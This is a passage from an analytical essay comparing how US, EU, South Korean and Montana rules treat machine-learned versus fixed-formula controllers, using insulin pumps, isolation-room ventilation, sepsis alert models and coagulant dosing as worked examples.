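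This approach would suit a learned controller because it limits the damage from a wrong output without requiring anyone to understand the neural network. A chlorine controller could fall back on a fixed dose, much as the language-model controller tested by Tian and colleagues falls back on the old water-level rule. The fallback would help if the network set the dose to zero, but not if it set an ordinary dose that was too low for that day's water.

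The remaining safeguards for a utility serving 3,000 people are the chlorine limit, a few samples a day, a certified operator and a periodic inspection. A wider definition of AI would not add to them, because the federal memorandum on AI binds only federal agencies and the utility is not one. Congress could do more for the utility's customers by lowering the threshold of 3,300 people, or by requiring continuous chlorine measurement at every plant that doses automatically. In the Netherlands, a wider definition might bring BOS within the AI Act, but the high-risk duties would not apply until its list of high-risk uses included flood defence.

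## Insulin pumps and other hospital devices that control treatment

Medical device law in the United States and the EU requires the controller to be checked before the first patient uses it, whereas American water law mostly requires checks on the water. Automated insulin systems are an example. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. A closed-loop insulin system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a program that uses the sensor's readings to set how much insulin the pump delivers.

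### One five-minute control cycle

Suppose the program calculates a new dose every five minutes with this simplified formula:

$$D = \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{G + 30r - G_0}{S} - A\right)$$

*G* is the glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), *r* is its rise per minute and *G*₀ is the target. *S* is how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and *A* is the insulin still active from earlier doses. The formula extends the current trend by 30 minutes, works out how much more insulin the patient will need, and delivers a tenth of that amount.

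If the reading is 180 and rising by 1 a minute, the forecast is 210. With a target of 110, an *S* of 50 and 0.6 units still active, the patient needs another 1.4 units, so the pump delivers 0.14. Five minutes later the program repeats the calculation with a new reading.

A learned version could replace the straight-line forecast with a neural network trained on months of readings. If the patient usually walks after lunch, the network might predict 150, and the dose would fall to 0.02 units. If it wrongly predicted a meal and a reading of 260, the dose would be 0.24 units. One such dose does little harm, but if the network repeated the prediction for an hour, the pump would add about 1.7 units to the 0.6 already active. If glucose had meanwhile levelled off at 180, that insulin would eventually lower it to about 64, below the usual threshold of 70 for low blood glucose.

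In the same hour, the fixed formula would have used the flat trend and aimed for 110. But it assumes that *S* is always 50. If hard exercise raised the effect of each unit to 80 mg/dL, the same 1.4 active units would lower glucose from 180 to 68. Either version would also overdose a patient whose sensor read far too high.

The Omnipod 5, a wearable insulin pump, has an exercise setting that reduces insulin delivery and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL, according to Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA clearance documents. If the program receives no glucose data for 20 minutes, it also limits delivery to a preset background dose. This fallback protects against a sensor that stops sending data, but not against a reading or prediction that is plausible but wrong.

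### Intended use and the glucose controller rule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease, regardless of the technique the software uses. Devices fall into three classes, and a new type of device stays in class III, the strictest, until the FDA reclassifies it.

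In July 2019 Tandem Diabetes Care asked FDA to classify its Control-IQ program, and FDA put it in class II that December. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote the decision into federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. The rule covers any device intended to "automatically calculate drug doses based on inputs such as glucose" and to command a pump to deliver them. Makers of similar controllers can now use the simpler 510(k) process, which requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

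The rule applies to both simple and complicated controllers. FDA's product database has one category for programs that raise or lower the flow of insulin and another for programs that only suspend and resume it, and both fall under section 862.1356. Innolitics' *SmartGuard Technology; Predictive Low Glucose Technology* describes a product that combines an adaptive algorithm with a rule that suspends insulin at a threshold. FDA cleared the algorithm and the threshold rule together.

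Class II devices must meet special controls, which are binding requirements for that type of device. For glucose controllers, they include:

- clinical data representative of the intended patients, and a study showing that users can operate the device safely;
- safe treatment when the connection to the sensor or pump fails;
- safe operation when incoming data fall outside the specified limits;
- a stored record of commands, alarms and malfunctions;
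- sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared for this kind of use, unless it accepts an alternative.

None of these controls mentions AI. The clinical data suit a learned controller because they show what happens to patients, so a reviewer can learn from them without understanding the network's weights. The control on out-of-range data is less useful. It would catch an impossible reading of 5,000 mg/dL, but the network in the example went wrong on readings that were all within ordinary limits.

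Makers also don't always submit new clinical data. Innolitics reports that, for the SmartGuard clearance, the maker relied on risk analysis and software testing and submitted no clinical data. Such evidence may be enough for a small change to a formula, since an engineer can work out how the change affects every dose. It would be weaker evidence for a retrained neural network.

FDA lists "latent flaws in software" among the risks of glucose controllers, and conventional software has killed patients. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine whose program contained nothing that anyone would call AI, gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. In one fault, a counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero, which made the program skip a safety check. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to block a dangerous beam, but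 the Therac-25 relied on software instead. The accidents became a standard argument for regulating medical software.

### Guidance for devices that respond to the body

Other hospital equipment uses the same kind of feedback. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists anaesthesia machines that adjust the drug to brain activity, ventilators that adjust oxygen to the level in the patient's blood, and infusion systems that respond to blood pressure. The guidance, which is not binding, applies to devices that adjust a bodily variable using feedback from a sensor on the patient, whatever control technique they use.

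FDA asks device makers to consider how patients differ, how a patient changes over time, and how other treatments affect the patient. For example, a ventilator's controller might work well until a nurse turns the patient over. FDA also warns that staff may trust the automation too much or lose the skill to take over. These hazards are the same whether the device uses a fixed formula or a neural network.

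FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning in this guidance. It tells makers of learned controllers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency in advance. The guidance therefore covers a learned controller's sensors, alarms and fallback, but FDA and the maker discuss the evidence on the learning itself case by case.

### What changes when FDA calls a device AI-enabled

FDA set out its additional expectations for AI-enabled devices in a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). An AI-enabled device has at least one software function that uses an AI model, which FDA defines as "a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction based on new input data".

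Read literally, that definition covers the fixed insulin formula, which predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead from each new reading. If an engineer removed the forecast and based the dose only on the current reading, the formula might no longer meet the definition, though it would be no safer. FDA probably does not intend this result, since it notes that many of the recommendations are specifically relevant to machine learning, particularly neural networks.

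The draft has chapters on data management, model development, performance validation and monitoring after sale. FDA also wants evidence on whether a device benefits patients of different races, sexes and ages similarly. The maker of the learned insulin controller might have to show that a network trained mostly on adults also works for teenagers. The special controls already require a warning against use in children, whatever technique the controller uses, unless evidence shows that such use is safe. The draft also covers how the maker chose and handled the training data.

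The uncertain definition of AI matters less here than under the EU's AI Act because FDA reviews the insulin controller whether or not it counts as AI. The AI label affects what evidence the manufacturer should submit. FDA can find an AI-enabled device substantially equivalent to one without AI, provided it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

The draft guidance is still not final. The FDA had it on its second-tier list of guidance to finish in fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

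In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which it thinks may carry risks that other AI devices do not. Its proposed framework takes into account how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses including device makers, supports this approach but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Both of FDA's factors also apply to devices without generative AI, such as a fixed-formula insulin controller, which acts every five minutes without a person's approval and can kill a patient with a wrong dose.

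### Approving changes in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA can instead approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), staff stressed that section 515C applies to all device types and that plans are optional.

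A plan has three parts. For the learned insulin controller, the description of changes might be "retrain the network each year on new readings, with the same inputs and outputs". The protocol would specify the test data and the results the new version must achieve, such as no increase in the time patients spend below 70 mg/dL. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits against the risks, including the risk that control improves on average but worsens for a few patients. If a retrained network failed the agreed test, the plan would not cover it.

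The maker of a fixed formula could also seek a plan, for example to lower the target from 110 to 100 after a specified test. But FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives detailed advice only for AI-enabled devices. At the webinar, FDA defined AI in nearly the same words as the OECD used in 2019, and that definition could also cover the fixed formula.

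These plans specify when retraining needs a new review, which the North American grid standards leave open. They also limit gradual drift, because a competitor that uses the insulin controller as its point of comparison must compare its product with the version FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan. However, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that research in *JAMA Health Forum* found that most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use such plans and called this a "missed opportunity".

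| US rule or guidance | Binding | Fixed insulin formula | Learned insulin controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a medical device | Yes | Applies | Applies |
| Special controls, section 862.1356 | Yes | Apply | Apply |
| Closed-loop guidance, 2023 | No | Applies | Applies, except to the learning |
| Change plans, section 515C | Optional | Available | Available |
| Change-plan guidance for AI, 2025 | No | Probably does not apply | Applies |
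| Draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, 2025 | No | Probably does not apply | Applies once final |

### The EU's highest class and the AI Act's extra layer

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from what a device is for. Rule 22 in its Annex VIII covers devices that deliver treatment and contain a diagnostic function that largely determines how they manage the patient. These include closed-loop systems, which are in class III, the EU's highest class. The rule doesn't mention AI, so both insulin controllers are in class III. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government to check products, must assess them before sale. The regulation's general requirements also cover the reliability of software, however its rules were determined.

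The AI Act adds its high-risk requirements only to the machine-learned version. That version qualifies as high-risk through the Act's product route because a wrong dose endangers the patient and a notified body must assess class III devices. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this applies whether the maker builds the program into the pump or supplies it later as a software update.

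Adaptive controllers are harder to classify. Suppose a program keeps the insulin formula but adjusts *S* to each patient's records. The program is only Level 1 on Poretschkin's scale, so the narrowest reading of the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI would exclude it, and the maker would have no obligations under the AI Act's high-risk rules. A careful maker would not rely on that reading. In either case, the notified body would review the program under the Medical Device Regulation.

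The high-risk duties for products start on 2 August 2028. A hospital that uses the controller professionally also has duties as a deployer, but a patient who uses it at home does not.

The AI Act has its own version of a change plan. Under Article 43(4), a system that continues to learn after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment. Unlike section 515C in the United States, this provision applies only to AI systems.

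Medical device makers already have to manage risks, run a quality system and write technical documentation, so some of the AI Act's duties overlap with existing ones. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets the Commission limit these overlapping duties where product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify which systems and duties this covers by 2 August 2027, a year before the rules for products begin to apply.

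For the insulin controller, the duties on risk management and quality systems are the most likely to be limited in this way. The rules on training data are harder to call duplicates, because the Medical Device Regulation has no comparable requirements. The legislators named unpredictable model behaviour and bias among the risks that the AI Act addresses in addition to product law.

Under the amendments, the notified body also checks the AI requirements as part of the medical device assessment, so there is no separate second inspection. Bodies that already assess medical devices may do this temporarily if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If too few apply, makers of learned controllers could wait longer for assessment than makers of controllers that use fixed formulas.

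### Ventilation in isolation rooms

Some hospital equipment protects patients without being a medical device. An isolation room for someone with tuberculosis has fans that extract more air than they supply. This keeps the pressure below that of the corridor, so air flows in when the door opens. The fans must also replace the air quickly. If they change it *N* times an hour and it mixes evenly, the share of airborne germs left after *t* hours, once the patient has gone, is

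$$e^{-Nt}$$

At 12 changes an hour, 1% remains after 23 minutes. At 4 changes an hour, 22% remains after 23 minutes, and it takes 69 minutes to reach 1%.

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to save energy by slowing a room's fans when it expects the room to be empty. If it slows them to 4 air changes an hour just after an infectious patient leaves, a cleaner who enters 23 minutes later without a mask breathes air with about 22 times as many germs as the hospital planned for. A fixed timetable could cause the same exposure if the patient left later than usual. The pressure gauge at the door might not reveal the problem, because slowing the supply and exhaust fans together can keep the room's pressure below the corridor's.

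FDA does not generally regulate building ventilation as a medical device, though it does regulate portable air cleaners sold for medical purposes. US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must follow a health care facilities code from the National Fire Protection Association. For ventilation, the code relies on Standard 170 from ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers. The standard requires new isolation rooms to have 12 air changes an hour, a pressure difference of at least 2.5 pascals, and a permanent pressure monitor. These limits apply whatever controls the fans, so the learned controller in the example would violate them. But nobody has to review its program before the hospital switches it on, whereas FDA would review an insulin controller before use.

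In the EU, national rules mainly govern hospital ventilation. Annex III of the AI Act does not list ventilation, so the learned controller would meet the Act's definition of AI but probably not count as high-risk. The EU's machinery law might cover the controller if it were a safety component of an air-handling unit. The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A program that the hospital's own engineers added to the building's control system might not count as part of a machine.

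In the United States, the result depends on who owns the hospital. If Veterans Affairs (VA) used the network to run its isolation rooms, the controller would probably be high-impact AI under M-25-21, because its output directly affects health and safety. VA would then have to follow the memorandum's minimum practices. A private hospital could install the same controller without following those practices, as long as the air changes and pressure stayed within the limits.

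## Sepsis alerts and triage software in hospitals

Much hospital software only warns staff or ranks patients for attention, whereas an insulin pump acts on the patient directly. One of the software's main uses is detecting sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Some hospitals look for it with a points score that a nurse can add up on paper, and others use a model trained on patient records. Both tools do the same job, so any difference in how a law treats them comes from how they were made.

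### One patient's points score

The Royal College of Physicians in London published NEWS2, the second version of its National Early Warning Score, in 2017. To score a patient, a nurse records seven things and gives more points the further each is from normal.

| Measurement | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
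| Systolic blood pressure | 104 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 108 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review by a clinician, and 7 or more calls for an emergency response. This patient needs an urgent review. If the patient were taking 20 breaths a minute instead of 22, the total would be 4 and the case would look less urgent.

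A shorter score, qSOFA, gives one point each for at least 22 breaths a minute, a systolic pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. The warning threshold is two points, so the same patient, who scores 1, triggers no alarm. *A Real‐Time Prospective Evaluation of the Prognostic Accuracy of SIRS, MEWS, NEWS2* found the same pattern when it compared such scores in a Greek emergency department. NEWS2 detected early instability, while qSOFA flagged patients whose organs were already failing, so qSOFA raised fewer false alarms but missed more people.

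The best-known trained model comes from Epic Systems, which makes health records software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes its two versions. The first, from 2018, used logistic regression. Like NEWS2, it added up weighted measurements, but software chose the weights to fit past records. The second, from 2022, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. It gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a hospital can refit it to its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 still used the first.

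### How well the Epic model finds sepsis

Andrew Wong and others tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases in that test and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

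The difference is probably partly because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order adds little.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same places. It still did fairly well, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only warnings that came before a clinician had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests. The improvement is real, but most alerts are still false because most patients do not have sepsis. The share of alerts that are correct is

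$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

where *s* is the share of sepsis cases that the model catches, *c* is the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, and *π* is the share of patients with sepsis. At Michigan these were 0.60, 0.83 and 0.041. In 1,000 encounters, 41 patients would develop sepsis. The model would warn of 25 of them, miss 16, and raise false alarms for 163 others, so about 13% of the patients it flagged would have sepsis. The other three systems did better, at 20% to 26%.

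The 60% figure is also favorable to the model because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour with no blood count available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour when there is no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model missed all of them, it would have caught about 42% of the total.

An alert threshold that suits one hospital doesn't necessarily suit another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. With thresholds chosen this way, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in only two of the four systems. The researchers therefore recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients. The study doesn't establish whether the alerts reduce deaths. Because the alerts were already live, they may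 have prompted some of the tests and prescriptions that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

The evidence that trained models beat simple scores is weaker. Wong and colleagues rank the second version above qSOFA and similar scores, but they base this on other published research and did not run the scores on the same patients. *Performance of the National Early Warning Score 2 for diagnosing bacterial sepsis*, a 2026 study of 120 patients at one centre in Vietnam, found an AUROC of 0.75 for NEWS2 and 0.73 for qSOFA, too close to separate. Both are lower than the Epic model's figures, but the patients were different, and sepsis is harder to detect in some groups than in others. Adding age, sex, route of admission and other illnesses to NEWS2 raised its AUROC to 0.82, so a few more facts about each patient can apparently bring a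 simple score close to the bottom of the Epic model's range.

### An exemption that turns on urgency

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments;
- it displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a test result;
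- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
- it lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on it.

None of these conditions mentions AI. One example of a device in FDA's current, non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is software that detects sepsis and alerts staff. FDA considers such an alert a specific diagnostic output and thinks staff in an emergency are unlikely to have time to check the reasoning behind it. It also warns that people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions.

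Two programs that use the same data can be regulated differently if one makes a more urgent prediction. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it as a device.

The guidance therefore treats both sepsis tools the same way. The Epic model fits the sepsis example, and so does a program that calculates NEWS2 from the health record and pages a nurse, even though people wrote every line of the score. FDA also lists a program that monitors hourly oxygen and pulse readings for signs of deterioration, because the agency counts repeated readings as a pattern. The guidance doesn't cover a nurse adding up NEWS2 on paper, because no software is involved.

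The developer of the NEWS2 program has a better argument against this result than Epic does. The statute requires only that the professional be able to review the basis of the recommendation, and a nurse can check seven rows of points in under a minute, even in an emergency. The guidance leaves little room for this argument, because FDA assumes that professionals can't review a recommendation independently when the decision is urgent.

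FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation, which it now tolerates where only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 version of the guidance went beyond the statute. The relaxed position does not help a sepsis alert, which also fails on urgency.

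If FDA or Congress narrowed the exemption, more developers would have to validate their software to FDA's satisfaction. They could not avoid that by replacing a trained model with a points score.

### Model cards for predictive tools

A second US rule does depend on technique. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies health records software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but Medicare's data-sharing programmes require hospitals to use certified software, and more than 96% of hospitals have it, according to the National Law Review. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a "predictive" tool with such software has had to give users 31 facts about it, including who paid for it, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and its known risks. This list is often called a model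 card. The developer must also manage those risks.

A tool is predictive if its algorithms or models "derive relationships from training data" and then produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. Both versions of the Epic model meet this definition. NEWS2 probably does not, because a committee of clinicians set its points. The rule has a shorter list of 13 facts for alerts of that kind.

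Under this rule, the size and simplicity of a score matter less than where its numbers came from, so even a simple score can count as predictive. A nurse can work out qSOFA by counting three signs, but it derives from data because researchers chose those signs in 2016 by fitting regressions to hospital records. The Vietnamese extension of NEWS2 would also count as predictive if the researchers fitted its weights to their patients.

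Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty falls on the software developer, and only for tools it supplies as part of certified software. A sepsis model that a hospital's own data scientists wrote needs no card. A wider definition would have put more of the developer's tools under the longer list, requiring more disclosure and risk management but no independent test of accuracy.

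ONC has decided to abolish the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency proposed to remove the cards along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, citing a lack of proven clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes only 14 criteria, but it still abolishes the cards and the duty to manage risks, effective 28 December 2026.

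According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule. Most of the public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly for the committees that choose, buy and check a hospital's software, not for clinicians treating patients. That objection is persuasive, because a committee has time to read about training data and can refuse to switch a tool on.

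Tools outside FDA's review are still subject to slightly more than the anti-discrimination rule, which Nonalgorithmic concludes is all that remains. To stay outside that review, a developer has to let professionals check the basis of each recommendation, and FDA recommends doing this by describing the algorithm, its data and its validation results. A developer who wants the exemption therefore has a reason to publish much of what the cards contained. Sepsis alerts cannot have the exemption, so hospitals that use them depend on FDA enforcing its rules.

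### Discrimination by paper chart or by model

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. The health department's 2024 regulation extends the ban to tools that support clinical decisions, and defines them as "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof". This definition covers both a paper NEWS2 chart and the Epic model.

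The hospital that uses the tool has this duty, not the developer. Since May 2025, a hospital has had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Standard NEWS2 has no such input, so only the general ban applies. The Vietnamese extension uses age and sex, so a hospital that adopted it would have to look for unfair effects, whether or not anyone called it AI.

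A hand-written score can discriminate even without such an input. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen through a fingertip, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. If the patient in the example had a true saturation of 92% but the oximeter showed 95%, NEWS2 would give 1 point instead of 2, lowering the total from 7 to 6. The patient would then get an urgent review instead of an emergency response. The hospital might never discover this through its duty to search, since oxygen saturation does not measure race.

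For years, many American laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate is 20 or below. The multiplication raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9, so a Black patient with that result had to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time. The US transplant network banned the adjustment in 2022. Anyone could run this formula on a pocket calculator, so a law limited to complex software would not have covered it.

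Wong and colleagues did the kind of check a hospital might use to meet its duty. They compared the Epic model's accuracy across age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group. But they counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If staff missed sepsis more often in one group, the missed patients would be counted as not having it, and a model that missed them too would look accurate.

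Repealing the model cards removes one of the easier ways for a hospital to comply with the anti-discrimination rule, though ONC cites that rule as a reason the cards are unnecessary. A hospital could have seen at once from a card listing a tool's inputs whether they included race or age. The health department has indicated that it may consider what information the developer supplied when it judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable.

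### Emergency triage in the EU

The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among the high-risk uses in Annex III. Software that ranks waiting emergency department patients by urgency could leave someone with sepsis waiting for hours, whether it uses a neural network or the NEWS2 score. Only the neural network will have to meet the full requirements, because the NEWS2 program follows only human-written rules.

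The neural network's provider could not easily claim the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. Profiling includes automatically processing personal data to predict someone's health.

A sepsis alert on a ward is further from triage because the hospital has already admitted the patient. Like the learned insulin controller, a learned alert can still be high-risk through the product route, because Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation generally requires a notified body to check software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Software that issues NEWS2 alerts would probably need the same medical device check but not have to meet the AI requirements.

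If software is classified as triage, a hospital that is a public body or provides a public service must also assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This duty applies to the Annex III route but not to the product route, so a hospital might have to do the assessment for its triage software but not for its sepsis alerts.

Under the narrowest reading of the Commission's guidelines on what counts as AI, a European hospital could use the first version of Epic's sepsis model, a regression model with a much weaker record, outside the AI Act, while the more accurate second version would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The same reading separates Poretschkin's two credit scorecards in much the same way. A court might well reject it, particularly because the regression model's developers derived it from patient data.

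| Rule | Who bears the duty | NEWS2 alert in software | Epic model, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Developer | Apply | Apply |
| US model cards, until 28 December 2026 | Developer of certified software | Shorter list | 31 facts and risk management |
| Section 1557 | Hospital | Applies | Applies |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Probably applies | Applies |
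| EU AI Act | Provider and hospital | Does not apply | High-risk |

### Whether trained models need more disclosure

The best argument for extra disclosure is that a hospital can't read a trained model the way it can read the NEWS2 table, or the way an inspector can read a fixed pump rule. A doctor who received alerts from Epic's first version could not have guessed that it relied on antibiotic orders, but a list of inputs would have shown this. Training data also matter, because a model fitted to patients at a large teaching hospital may work differently at a community hospital. NEWS2 gives the same points everywhere, although those points are a better guide to some patients than to others.

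The kidney formula is the best argument for regulating simple formulas as well as trained models. Doctors could read the formula, including its race multiplier, for more than a decade, but this openness did not prevent the harm. Someone had to ask how it affected Black patients' place in the queue, and section 1557 requires hospitals to ask that kind of question about any tool. A rule limited to trained models would also let a developer avoid scrutiny by turning a model's findings into a short, fixed table of points, without making patients any safer.

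Another weakness of disclosure is that a developer can choose which of several true figures to report. At Michigan, about 13% of the patients whom the Epic model flagged developed sepsis during their stay. If each 15-minute score counts separately, and only sepsis in the next four hours counts as a success, the share falls to 2%, or one case for every 69 alerts. The first figure suits a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, while the second is closer to a nurse's experience of repeated alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most research on such models for not evaluating them comprehensively, and a model card could have the same fault.

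It makes sense to require facts about training data only for tools fitted to data, and to require evidence about missed patients, false alarms and unequal effects for every tool. Hospitals can do some of this themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 facts into purchase contracts and to keep records of alerts that staff override. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to insist on such terms and the staff to test a model on its own patients. A small rural hospital may have neither, and could reasonably prefer a points score that its nurses can check by hand, even if a well-tested model would find more cases.

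## South Korean and Montana laws that name infrastructure

South Korea and the US state of Montana have each passed an AI law that singles out infrastructure. South Korea's names energy and drinking water, while Montana's relies on a list of critical facilities in another state law. Both laws are already in force, while the EU AI Act's high-risk rules for the sectors it lists start only in December 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the first general AI law in the world to apply in full. Park is a law professor who sits on the presidential council for AI strategy and has argued for amending the act. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed by the governor on 16 April 2025, is mainly a law against regulating computers, with one short section on infrastructure (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol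 Tracker*, 2025).

### Three ways to dose a coagulant

River water carries fine particles that settle slowly. Treatment plants add a coagulant, a chemical that makes the particles clump together so they sink or get caught in a filter. If the dose is too low, particles get through, and they can shield germs from the chlorine the plant adds later.

Suppose an engineer sets the dose with the formula

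$$D = 10 + 0.5\,T$$

where *D* is the dose in milligrams per litre and *T* is a reading of how cloudy the water is. At a reading of 20, the dose is 20. The engineer chose both numbers from experience, so this is conventional control.

A colleague could keep the shape of the formula and let software choose the numbers. To find the best dose for a sample, plant staff stir different amounts of coagulant into a row of jars and see which one clears. If the best doses at readings of 10, 20 and 30 were 15, 21 and 24, the straight line that fits them most closely is

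$$D = 11 + 0.45\,T$$

The two formulas give the same dose at a reading of 20. At a reading of 100, after a storm, the engineer's formula gives 60 and the fitted one gives 56.

In a third version, a neural network sets the dose after training on years of records that include the water's temperature and acidity. In cold water, where clumping is slower, it might set the dose at 30 when both formulas would give 20. In water unlike any in the records, it might set the dose at 5.

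### Human abilities and inference in the Korean act

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, published an English translation of South Korea's AI Basic Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). In that translation, the act defines artificial intelligence as the "electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as language comprehension, judgment, perception, reasoning and learning. It defines an AI system as an AI-based system that "infers results such as predictions, recommendations, and decisions" for a given objective. A controller must meet both definitions to count as an AI system, because the second builds on the first.

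The first definition compares the machine with a person. Experienced staff can look at muddy water and judge how much coagulant it needs, so the engineer's formula arguably implements human judgment electronically. The supplier could reply that the engineer did the judging and the formula only multiplies and adds. The definition doesn't settle this because it doesn't specify how much of a human ability the machine must have, which also leaves unclear whether it covers a pocket calculator, since calculators do work that once needed a trained clerk.

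A test of inference depends on how the system reaches its output, whether or not a person could do the same job. The OECD's wording requires a system to infer how to generate outputs, and it is doubtful that a formula with hand-picked numbers does that. In CSET's translation, however, the Korean act requires a system only to infer the results. A formula that calculates a dose from a reading comes closer to doing that, so the second definition may exclude little that the first covers.

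The neural network easily meets both definitions, because the list of human abilities includes learning and the dose it outputs is a decision. An expert system like MYCIN also meets them, because the list includes reasoning. The fitted formula probably does too, if choosing two numbers from three jar tests counts as learning.

Another part of the act suggests the legislators had trained systems in mind. Suppliers of the most important systems must be able to give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. The engineer's formula has no training data, which is a reason to exclude it from the act, though not a decisive one, because the supplier could state that there is none. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, criticises the act's definitions as too broad and urges the legislature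 to narrow the term "AI system".

### From a listed area to full automation

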